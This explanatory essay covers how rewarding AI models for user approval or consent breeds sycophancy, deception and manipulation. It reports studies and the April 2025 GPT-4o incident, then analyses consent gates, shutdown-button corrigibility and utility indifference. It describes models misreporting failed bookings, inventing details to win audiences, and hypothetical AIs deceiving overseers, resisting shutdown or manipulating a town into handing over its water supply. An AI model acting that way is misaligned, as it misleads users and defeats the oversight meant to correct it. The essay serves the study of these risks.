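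In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The simulated users still gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error, so the model could still get better ratings by avoiding the subject, and the veto removed only the most obvious way to avoid it. Uesato and colleagues' agent evaded a tampering detector in much the same way.

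Vetoes can fail even when they catch the obvious cases. In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. A slightly too encouraging reply may look harmless on its own, but if users consistently rate such replies higher, training can push the model well past the point where a reviewer would object.

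### Training to win an audience

Businesses and political campaigns have reasons to train models on approval even if chatbot developers don't. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and picked one. Training then made the model more likely to produce messages like the winner. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

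The table gives the results for that version. The gain in win rate is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception, defined as misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
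| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the news story had reported at least 78. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. The summary at the start of the paper makes the trade-off between success and truthfulness look more consistent than it was, partly because its figures for sales and elections pair one trained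 model's success with another's deception.

Deception probably explains little of the success. Llama made about 0.3 more misleading sales pitches per hundred after training. Even if each of these had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. By the same calculation, added disinformation accounts for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media. More likely, the audience preferred a vivid and specific style, and invented details came with it. Training then reinforced the details along with the style, as it had reinforced the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

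El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The trained model's advantage with simulated customers therefore also held with people. Participants judged only which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the test does not show whether the false claims misled anyone.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

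The best-known case outside the laboratory is the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI had added the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*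 (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reaction. The trial, which was based partly on ratings, failed to expose flattery that a reward based on ratings may have increased.

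In this incident, a deployed chatbot became more sycophantic after OpenAI added user ratings to its training. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison without the ratings. The company later said it would test models for sycophancy before release and would hold a model back over its behaviour even if users in trials liked it.

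*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9% of the user discussions it covered, including worries that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued the chatbot's affirmation as emotional support.

### What human raters prefer

Language models may learn sycophancy because human raters prefer answers that agree with them. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. They found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts. People and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

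Agreement is often the right response, however. A user who says that Paris is the capital of France should hear that they are correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with unsound ones. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user, and its judgments about whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of a human majority in 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers then compared the answers that people had preferred with the ones they had rejected:

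| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Preferred answer less validating | Difference on valid factual claims | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | -2.3 |

The last two columns show how much more often, in percentage points, people preferred the more validating answer to the less validating one. Overall, people leaned only slightly towards validation, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally validating. Much of the preference for validation concerned claims that deserved agreement. This is evidence against the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because annotators enjoy flattery.

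Human approval can still reward chatbots for validating users who are wrong. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, strongly favoured answers that validated moral and interpersonal claims the researchers' grader judged invalid. This preference grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes of users' claims rose from low to high, though in HH-RLHF, another dataset of human preferences, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Even if most users in the training data are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, and the chatbot will then agree with users who are wrong.

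The differences between datasets suggest that choosing different raters could help. HH-RLHF's ratings came from paid workers imagining themselves as the user, Chatbot Arena's from users voting for the answer they preferred, and Community Alignment's from annotators in five countries recruited for a study of differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from a broader population and rebalancing the data so that it does not favor validating users who need correction. They didn't train a model on such data, and the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the effect of choosing other raters is uncertain.

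Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. A small Llama model trained to satisfy judges who emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges who played them down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasizing them sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

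Some sycophancy arises without any further training. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Changing the ratings used in training might therefore not stop a chatbot from tailoring its stated opinions to information about the user.

### How flattery affects people and their ratings

Preference data records which answer people chose but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They first showed that sycophancy was common. On average, 11 leading models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases when responding to posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

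In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Half got a version that endorsed their actions, and half got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people in the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

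The experiments therefore provide evidence of both an effect on people and an incentive to produce it. Two other experiments, in which participants read about a conflict where online voters had judged them to be wrong, had similar results. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the advice came from an AI significantly changed participants' judgments of the conflict. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites another study with similar results, in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain but received higher ratings for quality.

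Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have rated the disapproving chatbot lower because it was unpleasant, rather than rating the approving one higher because it flattered them. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been right in the original conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to become more confident that they were right. The researchers also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not whether they later apologized.

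Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with three sets of instructions and, for comparison, with none. The "objective" instructions told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. The other two sets made it mildly or extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time with the objective instructions, 59.6% with no instructions, and 8.7% with the extremely sycophantic ones.

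About 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that some agreeableness raises ratings and that more of it adds little. But each study had roughly 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small difference that a developer training on millions of ratings could pick up.

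The objective version was also a successful mitigation. Its short set of instructions made the model much harder to talk out of a correct answer, without any retraining. Participants wrote about equally good final emails with every version and changed their opinions about equally often. But a developer choosing a version by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one.

### Ratings of disempowering conversations

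*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had on their own with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, whereas laboratory participants talk to a chatbot for a few minutes about a topic the researchers choose. An automated system searched these conversations for ones that could *disempower* users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

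To learn how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but far below average when users showed signs of having made judgments or taken actions that were not really their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it, and come back to complain. People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it. Training on ratings can therefore penalize harm that users notice, but it may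 reward harm they don't notice, which is the more serious failure.

The study doesn't show that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Users choose when to leave a rating, and people who ask a chatbot to make their decisions may be easier to please in general. Some may also want to defer to it for good reasons.

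Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model passes this incentive on to Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer scored highest by a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Users' raw ratings had suggested a worse result, so training the reward model for honesty and harmlessness may have offset some of the bias towards such replies, though it did not make the model favour answers that left decisions to the user.

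### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Developers who want to limit manipulation can measure it by counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies or by testing whether people change their minds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had no special training on approval, so the experiments show how a model can affect people but not what a model learns from being trained on approval.

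Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had instructions to push them towards one side. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. For others, the researchers gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Afterwards, participants stated their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment.

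In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they had not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or behaviour, and both generally did better than the cards. On the other topics, the version asked to manipulate did better on some measures. It strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements, but it was no better at getting people to commit money. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States.

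Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with these appeals, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

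If the pattern is real, developers can't rely on counting manipulative tactics to monitor training. Training on approval would probably make clumsy appeals to guilt rarer but keep any subtler influence that worked, so the count would fall even if the model were getting better at changing people's minds. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant changed in a similar way when it stopped claiming false successes and began asking about the weather.

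## Consent as a test of whether an AI outcome is a catastrophe

An AI system that is good at changing people's minds can use that skill to get their consent as well as their approval. This matters most when a designer uses consent to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. If the system persuades people to agree to a ruinous plan, the outcome doesn't count as a catastrophe under the designer's definition.

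### Why a definition of catastrophe might mention consent

Suppose that a designer forbids a system to bring about any outcome in which people lose their lives, their bodily integrity or control over their affairs. Surgery breaks this rule, because a surgeon cuts into the patient's body. So does retirement, when a founder hands a company to a successor, and so does a parliament's decision to let a central bank set interest rates. A system that enforced the rule would have to prevent all of these. They differ from an assault or a coup because the people who gave something up agreed to it, so the designer might add an exception:

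> An outcome is a catastrophe only if people lose their lives, bodily integrity or control without consenting to the loss.

This wording is a reconstruction that combines ideas from several AI researchers and is not any one researcher's definition. Under the exception, an outcome that would otherwise count as a catastrophe does not count as one if people consent to it.

Definitions of existential catastrophe usually leave out consent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several, including the philosopher Toby Ord's, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves prefers to speak of a large loss in the expected value of the future. One of Greaves's examples is a worldwide dictatorship with a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. It counts as a catastrophe because it makes the future so much worse, even if people voted for it. The consent criterion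 would exempt it if everyone affected had voted for it.

The consent criterion is attractive because it seems to spare the designer from judging which futures are good. People who disagree about that can still agree on whether somebody said yes. But a yes is not always valid consent, and a persuasive system can pass a test that checks only for a yes. Checking for valid consent requires the designer to make many of the judgments that the criterion seemed to avoid.

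### Boundaries, with consent as the exception

AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed building AI safety on *boundaries*, by which he means approximate causal separations between regions of physical or abstract space. Examples in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) include a person's skin, a cell membrane, a digital firewall and a national border. Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* points out that a system can respect a bacterium's boundary by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what the bacterium prefers.

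David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, adopted the idea for a safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture. People would keep powerful AI isolated and release only those of its plans that verifiably met safety criteria, such as violating no human's boundaries. He expects this to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary.

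*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) raised the need for a consent exception. A patient may consent to a surgeon cutting through their skin to remove a tumour, but davidad pointed out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon. He hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", which are rules for opening a boundary safely, would supply the exception. But he did not see how to work out the mathematics, so the formal proposal covered violations but not permission.

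davidad's test for a violation starts from a simplified model of a person, who takes in information through the senses and acts through the body. An action violates the boundary if it makes this model predict the person less well than a model that allows other causal routes across the boundary. By this test, ordinary speech is not a violation, even if it distracts someone, but enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside probably is. Destroying all their food sources is almost surely not a violation, so davidad would add separate goals such as providing food and clean water.

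Persuasion is much harder to classify. According to davidad, it is definitely not a violation to offer someone a bad trade that they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen, but showing them the advertisement might be, depending on whether it works like the influences people normally encounter. He called this a weak point of the concept, which he said needs additional criteria against psychological harm, including harm from superhuman persuasion.

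That weakness is a serious problem for a consent exception. If ordinary-looking persuasion violates no boundary, and consent excuses actions that would otherwise violate one, a system can persuade people to agree to be cut open and then do it without breaking either rule. One of davidad's suggestions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. This would prevent the persuasion, but someone other than the system would have to ask for consent.

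Another commenter argued that a boundary wide enough to guarantee safety would have to cover a person's entire state. Other people would then cross it constantly, and only "implied consent" would separate harmless crossings from harmful ones, making the boundary itself redundant. This argument seems right for influence on the mind but less convincing for physical violence, where skin marks a useful limit even before anyone asks about consent.

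### An overseer's verdict and the public's

A designer can also leave the definition of catastrophe to a judge. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) considers events so bad that they must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, an overseer reads transcripts of what the agent observed and did. The overseer should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible.

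The transcripts can be invented, so training can start before the agent has acted in the world. The developer searches for situations in which the agent would behave catastrophically, trains it on them with a reward of -1, and repeats this until the search finds no more. Since there are too many situations to try them all, Christiano suggests training an adversary to find the bad ones. Once deployed, the agent has no time to consult the overseer.

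Christiano's proposal doesn't mention consent, but the overseer's verdict has a similar role, because an outcome the overseer accepts doesn't count as a catastrophe during training. The agent has fewer chances to influence this verdict than to influence a user it talks to every day, but it can still learn to take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer of a powerful system to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system and has a solution to the informed oversight problem.

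One commenter noted that the overseer can't judge by outcomes alone. If the environment can produce any observation, it can produce a terrible one whatever the agent does, so no policy could avoid every catastrophe. An overseer judging consent would also need to see what the agent did beforehand, because a signed form and a finished operation don't show how the patient came to sign.

Public policy can make the approval of a whole population a condition for developing a technology. On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong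 public buy-in". More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The statement sets conditions for building a technology and does not define catastrophe. It also requires more than consent, since public enthusiasm could not lift the ban without scientific agreement. But it does not specify who counts as the public or how to measure buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, reports that 64% of Americans polled thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president then said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That number apparently includes everyone who did not choose the status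 quo, some of whom may have had no opinion. The missing definitions matter because a company that wanted the ban lifted could word its own questions just as freely, and could also influence the answers if its AI products advised many of the people polled.

### How a gate differs from a reward

When a system is rewarded for approval, each extra point of approval increases its reward. A consent gate adds no reward for consent itself, but it blocks an outcome until people consent. The system's incentive to influence people then depends on how much reward that outcome would bring.

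Let p₀ be the chance that people consent if the system asks plainly, and p₁ the chance if it shapes their answer. Let V_yes be the value of the outcome to the system with consent, V_no the value of what it gets without consent, and c the cost of the persuasion. The incentive to shape the answer is

$$(p_1 - p_0)(V_{\text{yes}} - V_{\text{no}}) - c$$

Suppose the outcome is worth 100 to the system with consent, its best alternative without consent is worth 10, and persuading people reduces the value it gets by 5.

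| How the system asks | Chance of consent | Expected value to the system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plainly | 0.1 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 |
| After shaping the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 - 5 = 86 |

Shaping the answer gains the system 0.8 × 90 - 5 = 67 points. If the outcome were worth 1,000 points to the system, the same persuasion of the same people would gain it 787. Requiring consent therefore creates little incentive to manipulate people when a minor favour is at stake, but may create an enormous one when control over an economy is.

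The incentive also depends on whether people would have consented without persuasion. If 95% would consent when asked plainly, even perfect persuasion would add only 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points, fewer than the system would lose by persuading. The system has most to gain from persuasion when people would otherwise refuse, which is the situation the designer built the consent gate for.

Raising the penalty for acting without permission gives the system a stronger reason to ask first, but no reason to ask honestly. In this example, the system already accepts a refusal and takes the alternative worth 10.

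*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proved a closely related result about shutdown buttons. A shutdown button resembles a consent gate because the agent may continue only while its programmers choose not to press it. If being shut down is worth too little to the agent, it will accept a loss to make the programmers less likely to press the button, for instance by deceiving them. If being shut down is worth too much, the agent will try to get the button pressed, and might deliberately do harm to alarm the programmers into pressing it. Both incentives disappear if shutting down and continuing are worth the same to the agent. In the consent example, setting V_yes equal to V_no leaves an incentive of -5, because the system would lose 5 by persuading and gain nothing.

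### Making the system indifferent to the answer

*Utility indifference* makes the two answers worth the same to the AI. Stuart Armstrong introduced it with the example of an AI that its makers don't fully trust, so they have someone ready to blow it up. Normally the AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed adjusting the AI's goals so that it values being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up. The makers would not have to understand the AI's other goals, but they would have to be able to add a correction to them.

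Soares and colleagues wrote the correction for a shutdown button, and it carries over to a consent gate. After taking action a, the system receives

$$U = \begin{cases} V_{\text{yes}} & \text{if people consent} \\ V_{\text{no}} + f(a) & \text{if they refuse} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{yes}} \mid \text{consent}; a] - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{no}} \mid \text{refusal}; a]$$

In the example, f is 100 - 10 = 90, so a refusal is worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as consent. The system's expected utility is 100 if it asks plainly and 95 if it gives up 5 to persuade, so it asks plainly. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this kind of correction will not give up any utility, however little, merely to change the chance that the button is pressed.

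One of the method's several known defects is that an indifferent agent can gain by what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent can instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. It then avoids shutdown only when the coin lands heads, which gives it 10 points. Since the correction makes shutdown worth as much as the agent expects when it isn't shut down, shutdown is now worth 10 as well, and building the arm raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10. A system behind a consent gate could likewise gain by provoking a refusal whenever its project was about to go badly.

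A variant gives the two answers fixed weights, whatever their real probabilities, and fails in a similar way. In an example from Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the AI treats the chance of a button press as fixed at 25%. If the AI commits to pressing the button only when the asteroid hits, it calculates as though the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical choices might fix the coin problem.

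They considered another defect harder to fix. An indifferent agent will not put any effort into keeping the button useful. Their example is an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop safely when someone presses the button takes a little extra work, and the agent won't do it, even if it would be a disaster for the machines to keep running. The correction makes up for whatever the agent loses in the shutdown case, so the agent has no incentive to prevent the disaster. With a consent gate, the system would have no reason to preserve people's ability to say no later, or to make sure its project could stop if they did.

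Indifference also gives a system no reason to inform people. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an improved version called causal indifference, in which the system evaluates its actions as though something outside its control had set the person's instruction. This gives it a reason to prepare for every instruction and to avoid building other agents that would ignore a shutdown. But if a patient wrongly believes that an operation is reversible, a causally indifferent system gains nothing by correcting the mistake.

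An indifferent system may also change people's answers by accident. It won't spend effort on persuading them, but if the most efficient way of doing its work makes people trust it blindly, it has no reason to avoid that way. Because the correction applies only once people have answered, a refusal is worth 100 to the system, while never asking may be worth only 10. The system would then gain by asking even when it expected people to refuse.

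Armstrong recommended using an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. He warned that if the agent became certain the comparison outcome was impossible, it would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction. Human consent is the kind of event he hoped to avoid, because its probability changes as people learn more and may come close to zero.

### When the test clears a catastrophe

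Suppose an AI system is trying to gain permanent control of a town's water supply, and that this would leave the residents much worse off. Most of them would refuse if asked plainly. The system can get their consent in several ways, each of which defeats a different safeguard.

The simplest way to manipulate consent is to give the residents false beliefs. The system tells them that the chance of a serious failure is one in a thousand when it is one in ten, and they agree to the takeover. If the criterion counts any yes as consent, the takeover is not a catastrophe, even though the residents agreed to a much smaller risk than the one they got. The system may also be able to get their consent without lying, by leaving an existing misunderstanding uncorrected.

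Correct information doesn't help if the system has changed what the residents want. The system could spend a year writing the town's news and entertainment, portraying local government as tedious and delegation as freedom. The residents would then hear the true failure rate and still agree, because they would no longer care much about running the town. Like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, they would sincerely endorse what their earlier selves would have rejected.

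In the discussion of boundaries, one commenter asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary, since cells let some viruses in. Cells also let in nutrients, and the commenter could not explain the difference without referring to preferences. Preferences don't settle the residents' case, though, because the designer must still decide whether to count their old preferences or their new ones.

The system can also get consent without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 30% of the residents already favour the takeover and that the rules require unanimous consent from a panel of twelve. A panel drawn at random would agree about once in two million draws. If the system may choose the panel, it can pick twelve supporters and get a unanimous yes the first time. The system can also choose when to ask. If each request has an independent 10% chance of a yes and a refusal is never final, asking 22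 times raises the chance of at least one yes to 90%, the same increase that persuasion produced in the worked example.

Finally, people may be too dependent to refuse. Suppose the system already runs the pumps, the town's engineers have moved away, and nobody else knows how to keep the water clean. If the residents' original situation is worth 0 to them, living under the system's control might be worth -50 and losing their water -100, so they will choose the system's control. They understand the choice, nobody has altered their values, and the whole town votes, yet they are worse off than if the system had never come.

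Carey and Everitt identify the same loophole in shutdown, where an agent can avoid being switched off by making itself indispensable. A comment on the boundary proposals describes a more extreme case, in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. People would die out even though the AI had crossed nobody's boundary. The compiler of the proposals replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but this doesn't cover an AI that never made a promise.

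Dependence can arise without any such plan. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push companies to hand decisions to AI, and that people will have less reason to develop skills that AI is expected to replace. Voting and consumer choice would then have less effect, because governments and markets would depend less on people's work. Each company and customer may freely agree to each step even though nobody consented to the result, so a consent test applied one step at a time would not detect a catastrophe at any stage.

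Such a system may also leave people formally in charge. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot trained to maximize the time a user spends talking to it. It can ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or it can shape the conversation so that the user never makes the request, in which case it never disobeys. The town council could likewise keep the right to overrule the water system while relying on it for every report about the water. Under the consent criterion, the takeover might then not count as a catastrophe, both because the residents agreed to it and because they never formally lost control.

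These failures make consent weaker evidence that a proposal is safe. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposals are good and 10 are disastrous, and that people who are asked plainly accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the disastrous ones. They accept 81 good proposals and one disastrous one, so about 1% of the accepted proposals are disastrous. If a system raises the acceptance rate for disastrous proposals to 90%, people accept nine of them. Disastrous proposals then make up 9 of the 90 accepted, or 10%, the same share as in the original 100.

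### Repairing the test

A designer could decide to count consent only if it is informed, free and revocable. Some of the rules needed to ensure this are straightforward. For example, an independent body can write the question, choose the panel by lot so that it isn't hand-picked, and limit how often the system may repeat a request.

Making sure that people are informed is harder. The designer could penalize the system for deception, but Soares and colleagues object that a penalty leaves the original incentive in place and gives the system a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly got around its vetoes. Even an honest system has to choose which of thousands of facts to mention, and judging which choices are fair requires an account of what makes influence illegitimate.

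To make consent free, the designer might require that people have an acceptable alternative. Carey and Everitt build a version of this into their definition of a controllable agent, which has three parts:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with the agent off.
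- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not leave the human below a neutral level of welfare, on average.

An agent that is obedient and cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant, provably leaves the human no worse off on average than the neutral level. The water system fails the caution condition because switching it off is worth -100.

But a requirement like this would exclude too much if it applied to every request for consent. A patient with a fatal tumour has no acceptable alternative to surgery, but most people think the patient can consent to it. A natural response is that the surgeon did not cause the tumour, while the water system caused the dependence. To use this distinction, the designer has to trace who took the alternatives away, which may be impossible when thousands of companies and customers did so gradually.

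Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that their conditions permit manipulation if the agent provides enough benefits alongside it. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. The proof therefore guarantees a good enough overall result, but not that people's decisions are their own. The designer also has to supply the measure of human welfare and the neutral level that the proof relies on.

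Revocable consent gives people a chance to recover from a mistake. If the town reviews the arrangement every year and the system has an independent 90% chance of being approved at each review, it has only a 35% chance of being approved at all of the first ten. But if the system's influence lasts, a town that it persuaded in the first year will probably still agree in the tenth. Each review also gives the system another reason to influence the residents, because it needs their approval to continue. And revoking consent is no remedy for death, or for a transfer of power that leaves people unable to take it back.

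A designer can list losses that count as catastrophes even if people consent to them, such as human extinction or a permanent transfer of authority over everyone. This is the most direct way to remove the incentive to manipulate, because the system gains nothing by obtaining consent that wouldn't make the outcome permissible. But it also overrides people who really do want the outcome. A list that included every death would forbid voluntary euthanasia, so a designer might restrict the list to losses that affect whole populations, on the grounds that a person can accept a risk for themselves but not for everyone else.

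Even a short list requires value judgments. Greaves points out that humanity might evolve into another species, or be replaced by beings with the same capacity for intelligence and feeling, and that neither is necessarily a catastrophe. A designer who lists extinction has to decide whether these cases count. The dictatorship in Greaves's example would escape a ban on permanent transfers of authority, since it leaves a 1% chance of overthrow. The designer could ban any transfer that people probably couldn't reverse, but would then have to choose a probability threshold, and someone would have to apply the rule. A system whose objective favored a forbidden outcome would have an incentive to persuade whoever maintains the list to remove it.

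## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

The simplest fix for an objective based on approval or consent is to count approval or consent only when the system did not get it by manipulation. A designer could discard ratings that followed manipulation, or penalize the system for them, while still rewarding honest advice and good work. The designer would need a test for manipulation, which may require a judgment about how people ought to influence each other.

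Four ordinary cases are useful for comparing the candidates:

- A teacher plays jazz to a bored pupil every week, and praises any sign of interest, until the pupil loves it.
- A therapist asks Charlie, who believes that he deserves all his failures, a planned series of questions that will lead him to doubt this. The therapist doesn't explain the plan, because it would work less well if Charlie saw where it was going.
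- A doctor who favours an operation says that 90% of patients survive it, not that 10% die, because patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first figure.
- A man who doesn't want his friend to board a plane tells her about recent plane crashes, all of which really happened.

Most people would probably accept what the teacher and the therapist do, object to the man with the crash stories, and disagree about the doctor.

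### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three groups: those that treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as tricking them into a faulty state of mind, or as pressuring them.

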